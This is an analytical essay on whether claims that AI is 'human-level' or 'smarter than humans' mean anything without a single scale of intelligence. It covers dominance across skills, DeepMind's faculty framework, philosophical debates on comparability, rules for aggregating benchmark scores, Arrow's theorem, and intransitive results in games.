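The size of the final lead depends on the assumption of equal growth. If developers concentrate on the weakest skill and it doubles twice a year, it reaches the human level after two and a half years, when the other two skills are at about 5.7 and 1.4 times that level. Some skills also have a ceiling. A machine can barely improve on a person who reads road signs correctly 99.9% of the time, except by being faster or cheaper. The multiples only make sense for abilities with a natural scale, such as the number of problems solved in a day. Whatever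 the growth rates, a machine has matched people on every skill only when its last skill reaches the human level.

AI Impacts rejects a looser meaning, "competitive with a human", which would cover a machine that has some superhuman talents but lacks some human skills. It finds this meaning hard to define, since a company may already pay more for a microscope than for a worker, but that doesn't make the microscope human-level in any interesting sense. AI Impacts also warns that, under the strict definition, predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically qualifies. For example, an AI could replace every hairdresser by offering slightly worse but very cheap haircuts, without ever reaching human level on quality.

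For any particular consequence, only the skills it requires matter. If a job needs just the first two skills in the example, the machine can do it at year 2, three years before it counts as human-level. The LessWrong page *relative ability* says the term "human-level" should arguably be avoided altogether because it has a record of derailing conversations. Avoiding the term seems too strict when a claim specifies the skills and what the AI is being compared with, but fair when it specifies neither.

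### Ten faculties and a human sample

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The testers keep the tasks private so that the system under test can't have trained on them. The system's result on each faculty is the percentage of a sample of adults that it outperforms.

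*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which DeepMind published in March 2026, describes three patterns in how an AI system can compare with people across ten faculties. In the first, the system is below the human median on at least one faculty, which the DeepMind team takes to show "significant cognitive weaknesses". In the second, it is above the median on all ten. In the third, it is at the 99th percentile on all ten. The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems because several faculties still lack good tests. When it published the paper, DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

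Few people would be above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, the share would be (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. The dominance formula above also applies here, because a person passes when ten correlated variables are all above their medians. It gives a pass rate of about 3.6% at a correlation of 0.3, 6.1% at 0.4 and 9.1% at 0.5. Faculties may well correlate more strongly than single tests do, since a score built from many tasks contains less noise, but even at a correlation of 0.7 only about 17% of people would pass.

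Real test results suggest the formula is about right. *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery* reports on five tests taken by a large reference group of children and adolescents. Of these, 62.4% scored at or below the 25th percentile on at least one test, so 37.6% scored above it on all five. If the tests were independent, only 24% would have done so. The formula gives 37.6% when the correlation is 0.35 and the threshold is moved from the median to the 25th percentile.

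By the wording of the first pattern, most people therefore have significant cognitive weaknesses. The DeepMind team is concerned because a system with a significant weakness in one faculty probably can't do some tasks that most people can. That makes sense for a system that is worse than almost everyone at, say, learning from experience, but much less sense for one at the 45th percentile, which is still better than nearly half the sample. A lower threshold would fit the reasoning better. With a threshold at the 10th percentile, about 35% of people would pass on all ten faculties if the faculties were independent, and more if they were correlated.

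The second pattern is also less of an overall victory than it sounds. The DeepMind team describes such a system as able to match at least half of the human sample. This is true on each faculty separately, but the people in that half differ from one faculty to the next. A system just above the median on all ten faculties dominates only the people who are below the median on all ten. They make up 4% to 9% of the sample if the correlations between faculties are 0.3 to 0.5. About as many people are above the median on all ten and dominate the system. The system is incomparable with everyone else, which is more than 80% of the sample.

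The median profile also doesn't describe a typical person. The US Air Force ran into this problem when it designed clothing and equipment for the average man. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, took ten body measurements of 4,063 airmen and counted a man as average on a measurement if he was within roughly the middle 30%. Of the 1,055 men of average height, 302 also had an average chest. After five measurements 28 men were left, compared with about six if the measurements had been independent, because body measurements are correlated. Two men were left after nine measurements and none after ten.

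The third pattern, in which a system is at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, comes much closer to dominance. At most 1% of people are above that level on each faculty, so at most 10% are above it on any of the ten. The system is therefore at least as good on every faculty as 90% or more of people, however the faculties are correlated. If the correlation between faculties is 0.4, a normal model predicts that about one person in a million would reach the 99th percentile on all ten, although the model is least reliable so far from the average.

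### Most tasks instead of all

DeepMind's earlier framework didn't require success on every dimension. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems by performance (how well they do a task) and generality (how many tasks they do that well). A "Competent" AGI is at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" requires outperforming everyone. When Mollick asks whether Claude Fable 5.2 is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks, he is close to asking whether it is Competent.

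The phrase "skilled adults" makes the standard higher than it first appears, because the comparison group changes with the task. Morris and colleagues compare a system's English writing, for example, only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A Competent AGI would have to match the typical programmer at programming and the typical lawyer at law, which hardly any individual can do. The 2026 framework uses the same sample for everything, so a system could be above the sample's median at programming and still be worse than almost every programmer.

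Requiring most tasks instead of all of them makes the standard much easier to meet. With ten independent faculties, about 1 person in 1,000 is above the median on all ten, but about 11 in 1,000 are above it on at least nine, 55 on at least eight and 377 on at least six. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably not 100%, since we call people generally intelligent even though they aren't good at everything. They leave open the exact share and whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. A system that was good at everything except learning would pass a nine-out-of-ten rule unless learning were compulsory.

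## Whether "smarter than humans" means anything without a single scale

A rule that requires most tasks still needs a list of tasks and a decision about how much each one counts. Some writers think that any such decision is arbitrary, and conclude that the phrase "smarter than humans" has no meaning. The technology writer Kevin Kelly put this view forward in 2017, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. The argument has three premises:

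1. Intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale.
2. There is no non-arbitrary rule for combining these scales into one.
3. Calling one mind smarter than another makes sense only if there is such a rule.

Kelly supports the first premise with animals. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. If intelligence were a single dimension, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by it, but zoologists have no such ranking. Kelly doesn't state the third premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

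In his reply, Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Edward Felten takes no side on whether human intelligence has one dimension or many, and thinks the question is open for machines. He writes that AI researchers had mostly built separate solutions for separate problems, but that a later system might unify them. That has partly happened since, as a single model now does very different kinds of work, though its abilities are still uneven.

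Kelly's support for the second premise is weaker. He points out that nobody has a single metric for intelligence, but concedes that someone might discover one. Nobody had a temperature scale before the thermometer either. The lack of a metric suggests that we can't yet rank minds precisely, which is a much weaker conclusion than that ranking them is meaningless.

Felten's main objection is to the third premise. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is better at it than Felten because they are all far ahead of him on each skill. This is dominance, and we can establish it without a rule for combining the skills. A reader who commented on Felten's post found the analogy only partly satisfying, because we know the component skills of centre field much better than those of intelligence. That makes a claim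 of greater intelligence hard to check, but the claim still has meaning because anyone who supplies a list of skills can test it.

Kelly has a second argument, which matters even if Felten's reply is right. He argues that engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, so "no one entity will do all we do better". This prediction makes sense only if doing everything better than people means something. The trade-off also applies only within a fixed budget, which weakens the argument. Suppose a person has 5 units of each of two skills. A machine with 10 units to divide between them can beat the person at one skill only by falling behind on the other, but a machine with 30 units can have 15 of each. Specialised machines may beat the 30-unit machine at each skill, but it will still be ahead of the person at both.

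### The same argument about size

On 1 April 2017, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues published *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which offers seven mock proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. The second concerns "human-level largeness", which could mean matching the average person's height, volume, weight, or even the logarithm of girth times the square of height. According to this mock proof, there are infinitely many such measures and people who talk about supersized machines have no particular one in mind, so their predictions are not even well formed. It also concludes that any future machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. In a footnote, they acknowledge that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

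The joke works because a container ship is obviously larger than a person. It is longer, wider, taller and heavier, so it is larger whichever measure we choose and however we combine them. The parody therefore refutes Kelly's third premise. It also shows that the existence of many measures does not imply that no machine will be ahead on all of them.

Kelly's first two premises still hold. A bamboo pole four metres long and weighing three kilograms is longer than a person and much lighter. Whether it is "larger" depends on what we want to know, such as whether it will fit in a car or whether we can carry it. Today's AI models are more like the pole than the ship, because they exceed people in some abilities and fall short in others.

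The parody also gives little reason to expect that future models will be like the ship. Measures of size tend to rise together because of geometry. Doubling every length of an object multiplies its volume by eight, and its weight too if the material stays the same. No similar law connects the ability to prove theorems with the ability to read pictures.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a better case for the second premise. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. But there are an enormous number of possible goals and environments, and no privileged way to sort them into types or decide how much each type counts. So for any way of turning abilities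 into a score, there will be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

Ruth and the AI model from the earlier example show how this happens. Ruth scores 5 in mathematics, 7 in writing and 9 in reading pictures, and the AI scores 9, 8 and 3. Two reasonable weightings of these skills rank them differently. If Model X weights the three skills equally, Ruth averages 7.0 and the AI 6.7. If Model Y gives mathematics half the weight and the other two skills a quarter each, the AI leads by 7.25 to 6.5.

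This is a good argument against a scale that gives every mind a number. It is weaker against comparisons in general, because Model X and Model Y can rank one pair differently and another pair the same way. For example, both models rank Ruth above Omar because she dominates him.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using people as the standard. The standard keeps changing. Chess, for example, stopped counting as a sign of human-level intelligence once machines could play it well. The standard also favours whatever our species happens to be good at. People learn languages easily, but they have small working memories and are slow at arithmetic. IQ tests don't solve these problems, because even if a high score goes with broader ability in people, it may not in a language model. An above-average score therefore doesn't show that a model has reached human-level general intelligence.

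Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the scale from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, in how it acts or in the mechanisms behind its actions. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and AI is the strangest we have met. Because strangeness depends on resemblance rather than ability, a strange mind can be more or less capable than a familiar one.

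They expect AI to stay strange, combining superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. This has held up well so far. They also think a system with a mixed profile is much more likely than one that beats people at virtually every intellectual task, because people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI works differently from us. But this conclusion doesn't follow from a difference in design alone. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, yet people aren't better than it at any kind of arithmetic.

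### Errors on easy tasks

Critics of AI often point to mistakes that no person would make. In a classic example, an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, mislabels an image after someone alters it too slightly for people to notice. Many researchers took such failures as proof that the programs had never learned the concepts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose 2019 experiments showed that classifiers respond consistently to features of the data that people can't see. On this account, the classifier has a blind spot comparable to human optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that we lack general intelligence.

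Chilson and Schwitzgebel suspect that the critics are assuming a single scale, on which one outrageous mistake would place a system far below humans. But even someone who believes in a single scale can allow for lapses, since grandmasters occasionally blunder and are still stronger players than the rest of us. Inferring low overall ability from one mistake is wrong because it relies on the correlation between human abilities, which may not hold in an AI model.

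An error on an easy task still shows that the system is unreliable on tasks of that kind, which may be decisive for a job that includes them. It also casts doubt on any claim that the system beats people at everything. Under Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, a system that failed at easy tasks of many different kinds would be less general, because it would achieve fewer goals in fewer environments. But they reject judging the whole system by one failure, a few similar failures, or one success.

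### Whether people are the general case

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, had already suggested in a talk in Paris that artificial general intelligence is a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized" (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). He went further on a podcast, calling general intelligence "complete BS". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that the generality people feel they have is an illusion. For example, he said we are bad at chess because we lack the memory and speed to search through many possible moves.

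Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and today's large AI models are approximately such systems. As for chess, he found it remarkable that a species that evolved for hunting and gathering invented the game at all, along with science and the 747.

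Despite their tone, LeCun and Hassabis both accept that people are better at some things than at others, and that no finite mind is good at everything. LeCun measures people against all possible tasks, while Hassabis measures them against what their kind of mind could learn. The appeal to unlimited time and memory can't rank anyone, because two systems that could each learn everything eventually would tie, even if one were far ahead after a week. Kelly argued similarly in 2017 that all computers are equivalent if we ignore time, but that real ones never have unlimited time or memory. Hassabis's examples of what people have invented are better evidence that human abilities are broad.

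LeCun has since co-written a paper that proposes "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as a replacement for AGI, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. But "smarter than humans" can still have a meaning even if LeCun is right that people are specialists. If human abilities are only a small part of all possible abilities, we can still compare an AI with people on those abilities, which cover most of the work we want done.

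### Agreement across weightings

Many ordinary words have the same problem as "smart". Whether Suzy is healthier than Bill depends on their hearts, muscles and freedom from disease, and there is no formula for how much each counts. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, call such words multidimensional, and list "athletic", "democratic" and "large" among their examples. In their account, a comparison such as "healthier than" relies on an aggregation function, a rule that combines the values on each dimension into an overall order. Context rules out some of these functions, and the rest are admissible. A comparison is determinately true if it is true on every admissible function, determinately false if it is false on every one, and neither if the admissible functions disagree.

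Suppose the admissible functions are all the weighted averages that give each of the three skills at least 20% of the weight. (This assumes that points on different skills are comparable. If we know only how the AI and people rank on each skill, Arrow's theorem severely limits the available rules.) The AI beats Ruth by 1.4 points when mathematics gets 60% of the weight, but Ruth wins by 2.6 when reading pictures gets 60%. So "the AI is smarter than Ruth" is neither determinately true nor determinately false.

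If the AI's picture-reading score rises from 3 to 8, the AI still doesn't dominate Ruth, who scores 9. But it is now ahead of her on every admissible weighting, even the one that gives pictures 60%, so "the AI is smarter than Ruth" has become determinately true.

Agreement across weightings is easier to achieve than dominance, and usually closer to what people mean by "smarter". If a system leads its rival by 5 points on each of 99 skills and trails by 1 point on the hundredth, neither dominates. But the rival has the higher weighted average only if the hundredth skill gets more than five-sixths of the total weight. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find it implausible that one thing is healthier or smarter than another only if it is at least as good in every respect, because that rule would leave far too many pairs unranked.

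Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that the admissible weightings of intelligence are far more varied than in this example. If every possible goal in every possible environment counts, including echolocation and survival in interstellar space, some weighting will favour almost anyone. But they use a similar test themselves when they write that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". A comparison can pass this test even if there is no single scale. Comparisons pass more often when the context rules out more weightings, so a claim about "intelligence" with no context is the hardest to establish.

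### Parity and its rivals

That leaves the pairs that the weightings rank differently. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that we can say more about these pairs than that we can't rank them. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems more creative than the other, but it also seems wrong to call them equally creative.

The reason is what Chang calls the small-improvement argument, which also applies to Ruth and the original AI. Suppose that neither is smarter than the other, and that the AI's writing score then rises from 8 to 8.1, making it slightly better than it was. If it had been exactly as smart as Ruth before, it would now have to be smarter than she is. But a tenth of a point in writing hardly seems enough to make a system that excels at mathematics smarter than someone who reads pictures superbly. So the two were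 not equally smart to begin with.

Many philosophers conclude that such pairs are incomparable. Chang disagrees. If we lower the AI's mathematics score to 4 and its writing score to 6, it is worse than Ruth at all three skills, so the two are clearly comparable. We can then restore the lost points a tenth at a time. Chang argues that no single tenth could make a comparable pair incomparable, so the original AI must also be comparable with Ruth. Since it is neither smarter than Ruth, nor less smart, nor equally smart, Chang concludes that there must be a fourth relation, being "on a par".

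Chang admits that the chain fails if dominance is the only rule of comparison. Ruth dominates an AI with scores of 5, 7 and 3. If the AI's mathematics score rises to 5.1, she no longer does, so under this rule a tenth of a point does make the two incomparable. The chain works only where we can balance a gain in one skill against a loss in another.

Another objection is that the chain resembles the puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but we can't conclude that a single grain is a heap. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang's chain relies on the vagueness of "comparable", just as the puzzle relies on the vagueness of "heap". D'Ambrosio and Hedden favour the rival view that either the AI is at least as smart as Ruth or she is at least as smart as it is, but it is vague which.

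Chang answers that we settle vague cases differently. Two people who have to sort a half-bald man into "bald" or "not bald" may as well toss a coin, but if they disagree about how Mozart compares with Michelangelo, they can give reasons, and tossing a coin would be inappropriate. That seems right about the weights in a comparison of abilities, because a mathematician and a payroll manager can each explain why one skill matters more. But they may disagree only because they have different purposes. Once they agree on a purpose, much of the puzzle about Ruth and the AI disappears, whether or not there is a fourth relation.

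Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reject both parity and incomparability. They argue that the logic of words like "smarter" guarantees that one of two minds is smarter or they are equally smart, provided the word applies to both and keeps one meaning throughout. One of their arguments relies on the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, dispute the arguments based on that principle. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in their survey *Incommensurable Values*, describe another possibility, that one of the ordinary relations (better, worse or equal) holds but we don't know which.

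This dispute matters less for claims about AI than its length suggests. Whether Ruth and the original AI are on a par, incomparable, or related in some way that is vague or unknown, their three scores alone don't justify calling either one better.

### Claims that survive

We don't need a common scale to claim that an AI is better at one ability, or at every ability in a stated list. Chess engines are better than people at chess, whatever we decide about intelligence. A claim that an AI is better for a stated purpose may need only a rough weighting of abilities. With the original scores, the AI beats Ruth whenever reading pictures gets less than one-seventh of the total weight. An employer who needs mostly mathematics and writing can therefore prefer the AI without deciding which of the two matters more. If reading pictures gets more than two-fifths, Ruth wins however we divide the rest.

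Claims about how much smarter one party is are harder to support, even when the order is clear. Once the AI's picture-reading score has improved to 8, it leads Ruth on every admissible weighting, but its lead ranges from 0.4 to 2.4 points depending on the weighting. We can then safely say that the AI is smarter than Ruth, but not that it is much smarter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that claims of exponential growth in intelligence have the same weakness, because they require a quantity of intelligence to plot. The number of problems solved per day can grow exponentially without any such quantity.

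Without a single scale, AI would overtake people over a period rather than on one date. Suppose the AI's picture-reading starts at 3 and improves by one point a year while everything else stays the same. It is ahead of Ruth from the start if mathematics gets 60% of the weight, after one year if all three skills count equally, and after four years and four months if reading pictures gets 60%. It is ahead on every admissible weighting only from then on, and it takes six years to dominate her. Felten expected machines to surpass us this way, gradually and in more and more dimensions.

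## Turning many abilities into one score

When reasonable weightings produce different rankings, anyone who still wants a single number has to choose a rule for combining the scores, and that choice can change who ranks first. Suppose AI system A scores 90, 90 and 20 on three tests, and system B scores 62 on all three. A has the higher plain average, 66.7 to 62. B has the higher geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together), 62 to 54.5. B also has the higher minimum score, 62 to 20.

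People who agree to average the scores may still disagree about the winner. If the third test has a weight of w and the other two share the rest equally, A's average is 90 − 70w and B's is 62, so A leads only while w is below 0.4. Weights can also change by accident. If a benchmark includes two nearly identical versions of the third test, that skill makes up half of the average, and B wins by 62 to 55.

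The average, the geometric mean and the minimum are all generalised means. For n scores, the generalised mean is ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p)/n)^(1/p). The exponent p controls how far a strong score can make up for a weak one, which *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) treats as a basic question for anyone who combines benchmark results. The formula gives the average at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. A beats B if p is above about 0.58 and loses if p is lower.

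### Ten abilities at 10% each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a plain average. They define AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Their list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to the total:

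| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gets more than half of the points even though it can't store new long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that such a system should count as generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, similarly objects to averaging because abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory and learning needs long-term storage, so strength in one area can't make up for a missing ability in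 another.

Fourati's alternative is to calculate the generalised mean for every p from −1 to 1 and average the results. GPT-4's score then falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total in the table.)

The new rule changes the size of GPT-5's lead but could never have put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 dominates it, scoring at least as high on all ten abilities and higher on seven. The two can at most tie, as they do under the minimum, where both get zero. The choice of rule also doesn't change what counts as AGI, since a system reaches 100% only with full marks on all ten abilities, whether we average the scores or take the minimum. The dispute is about what a partial score such as 57% means.

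The stricter rule, the geometric mean, gives zero if any score is zero, so GPT-5's zero for memory should make its overall score zero. Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down. Using 1% of full marks instead would give GPT-5 about 39%. The result therefore depends heavily on the replacement value, even though nobody can measure the difference between a millionth of human memory and none.

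GPT-5 scores 24% on the new measure and 58% on the plain average. As evidence for the new measure, Fourati points out that 24% is closer to the model's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because a percentage on one test depends on how hard the questions are, so an easier set of puzzles would have matched the plain average.

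Fourati also applied the method to 17 benchmark results that Google DeepMind published in 2025, where it does change the order of two models. GPT-5.1 has a higher plain average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 to 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 to 42.3), even though it was ahead on 13 of the 17 benchmarks. Its geometric mean is low mainly because it scored 3.5 on a test of understanding computer screens, where Claude scored 36.2. On a very hard mathematics contest, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0 and Claude 1.6. That gap may well be chance, but in a geometric mean it counts as much as one between 50 and 80.

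A third model, Gemini 3 Pro, beat both on 16 of the 17 benchmarks and trailed by at most one point on the other. The choice of rule hardly matters when one system is this far ahead, and Fourati found that Gemini 3 Pro led for every value of p from −1 to 1.

### Tests as voters

Averaging test scores treats a point on one test as worth as much as a point on another. Some benchmarks avoid this by using only each test's ranking of the models. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates.

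Elections have a well-known problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining the voters' rankings can meet four reasonable conditions at once. For tests and models, the conditions are:

1. The rule produces a consistent overall ranking whatever the tests show.
2. If one model beats another on every test, it also ranks higher overall.
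3. The overall order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two.
4. No single test always decides the overall order.

The proof shows that any rule that meets the first three conditions must break the fourth. Call a group of tests decisive if, whenever they all put one model above another, the overall ranking does too, whatever the remaining tests show. By the second condition, all the tests together are decisive. Now take any decisive group of two or more tests, split it into two parts, and suppose the tests rank models X, Y and Z like this:

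- **First part:** X, then Y, then Z.
- **Second part:** Y, then Z, then X.
- **All remaining tests:** Z, then X, then Y.

Both parts put Y above Z, so the overall ranking must too. If the overall ranking also puts X above Z, it agrees with the first part and disagrees with every other test on that pair. If it doesn't, then X is below Y, and the ranking agrees with the second part and disagrees with every other test on X and Y. By the third condition, this holds wherever the tests place the remaining model. A further step uses the second condition to extend the result from one pair of models to all pairs, so one of the two parts is decisive without the other. We can keep splitting until a single test is decisive, and that test always determines the overall order.

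The same three orders occur in real data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses results from HELM, a public collection of language model test results. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. If each measure gets one vote, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two votes to one. Majority voting therefore breaks the first condition.

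Many benchmarks rank models by win rate instead, which is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. This always gives a consistent ranking, but it breaks the third condition. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, three models take nine tasks. Their order from best to worst is 1, 2, 3 on four tasks, 2, 3, 1 on three tasks, and 3, 1, 2 on two tasks. Models 1 and 2 each win 10 comparisons and tie for first place. A fourth model is then added. It is worse than model 2 on all nine tasks but better than model 1 on three. Model 2 gains nine wins and model 1 gains six, so model 2 now leads by 19 to 16, although the order of the first three models is the same as before on every task.

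Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect in HELM. On questions about world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 among 15 models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude below GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. Similar reversals were possible in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Arrow's theorem shows that such failures must be possible, but not that they are common. Gordienko and colleagues think the first condition is too strict for benchmarks, because test results follow patterns. If all the measures roughly agree, or if the models lie along a single line and each measure favours one region of it, majority voting gives a consistent ranking. It did so in every case they checked with three measures of accuracy, and in about 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two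 of efficiency. People and AI systems differ in cost and speed as well as in quality, so comparisons between them are more like the cases that include efficiency.

When majority voting gives no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model beats every other. If none does, they look for the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 other datasets, 40 gave a full ranking and another 21 had a model that beat all others. For 18 of the remaining 19, the method narrowed the models to a shortlist, which is often enough for a buyer who needs one model.

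### What comparable scores change

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that combine rankings. If scores on different tests are comparable, a plain average avoids the problem because it always gives a consistent ranking, and adding a new model doesn't change the other models' averages. But what counts as comparable depends on the rule used to combine the scores.

The average requires a point to be worth the same on every test. Suppose the third test is marked out of 200 instead of 100, so A scores 40 and B scores 124. B then wins on the average by 82.7 to 73.3, because doubling the scale doubles the test's weight. B still wins on the geometric mean, as before, because doubling the scale multiplies both systems' results by the same factor. But the geometric mean needs a meaningful zero. If the third test instead adds 40 free points to everyone's original score, A scores 60 and B scores 102,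 and A wins on the geometric mean by 78.6 to 73.2. Free points don't affect who wins on the average, because both systems gain equally. Multiple-choice tests create this problem for the geometric mean, since guessing earns points.

Zhang and Hardt add that tests can differ in how hard it is to improve on them. If five points are easy to gain on one test and very hard to gain on another, averaging the scores rewards developers for working on the easy one. Developers can also train a model on the benchmark's own datasets, which *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses as manipulating a vote. Every point gained this way raises an average, but when only rankings count, the training helps only if it lifts the model past a rival on some task.

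Zhang and Hardt found that benchmarks face a trade-off between diversity and stability. They measured diversity by how much the models' ranking varies between tasks, from 0 when every task gives the same ranking to 1 when the rankings are no more alike than random ones. To test stability, they looked for the seemingly irrelevant changes that would most alter the overall ranking. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced part of a task's answer key with random answers, which shrinks the gaps between models but keeps their order on that task. For benchmarks that use win rates, they added weaker models.

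The more diverse a benchmark was, the more easily its ranking changed. For benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96. OpenLLM, which combines common-sense, mathematics and science questions, had a diversity of 0.82, and the search reversed the order of 54% of all pairs of models. SuperGLUE, whose language tasks are similar, had a diversity of 0.13, and only 12% of pairs were reversed. For benchmarks that use win rates, the correlation was lower, at 0.61, but in more than half of them a leading model could still move by at least half the length of the table of leading models.

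These are worst cases, because the search could randomise up to 99% of a task's answers. When at least half had to stay correct, the share of reversed pairs in OpenLLM fell to 13%. It is also debatable whether the changes are irrelevant, because in an average, randomising part of a task's answers has the same effect on the ranking as reducing the task's weight. The search therefore measured how much the ranking depends on the weights, which determine the order unless all tasks rank the systems the same way. This is a serious objection to a diverse benchmark if its designers gave every task the same weight only because they had no better idea, but not if the weights have a good justification.

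### Results that run in a circle

The circle in the HELM example appeared because three measures disagreed, but in games a circle can appear with only one measure, winning. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes three programs that play the board game Go. Two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a network that judges positions and the other using a network that proposes moves, and the third was Zen. The position-judging version beat the move-proposing version in 70% of their games, the move-proposing version beat Zen in all of their games, and Zen beat the position-judging version in 60% of their games.

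No ranking can agree with all three results. Elo ratings, the system behind the chess ratings mentioned earlier, give each player a single number and so always produce a ranking. Here they predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues corrected this by adding two numbers that describe each player's style and a formula for how styles match up. The new system predicted the right favourite every time, but it no longer identifies a best player. Games like these may not have one. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that a "best agent" isn't guaranteed to exist.

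How often this matters depends on the level of play. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that most games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top. The height is skill, and the width is the number of ways players can beat each other in circles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). The top is widest in the middle, where many styles of play have strengths and weaknesses, and narrows towards the strongest players.

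Go provably has a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each of which beats the next. In the proof, both players first place stones on their own half of the board as a code that identifies their strategy. Each then looks up whether their strategy is supposed to win or lose against the opponent's, and plays accordingly. Nobody plays like this, so the proof shows only that such circles exist. The evidence for the shape comes from computer experiments with about 1,000 players per game, in games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) between people.

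If the strongest players lie near the narrow tip, a single rating describes them fairly well, which supports using ratings to compare chess engines with grandmasters. A single rating is less reliable for an AI that is strong on average but has an exploitable weakness, because a rating from ordinary games would not reveal that weakness. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that human players found exploits against OpenAI Five, an AI that played the video game Dota 2.

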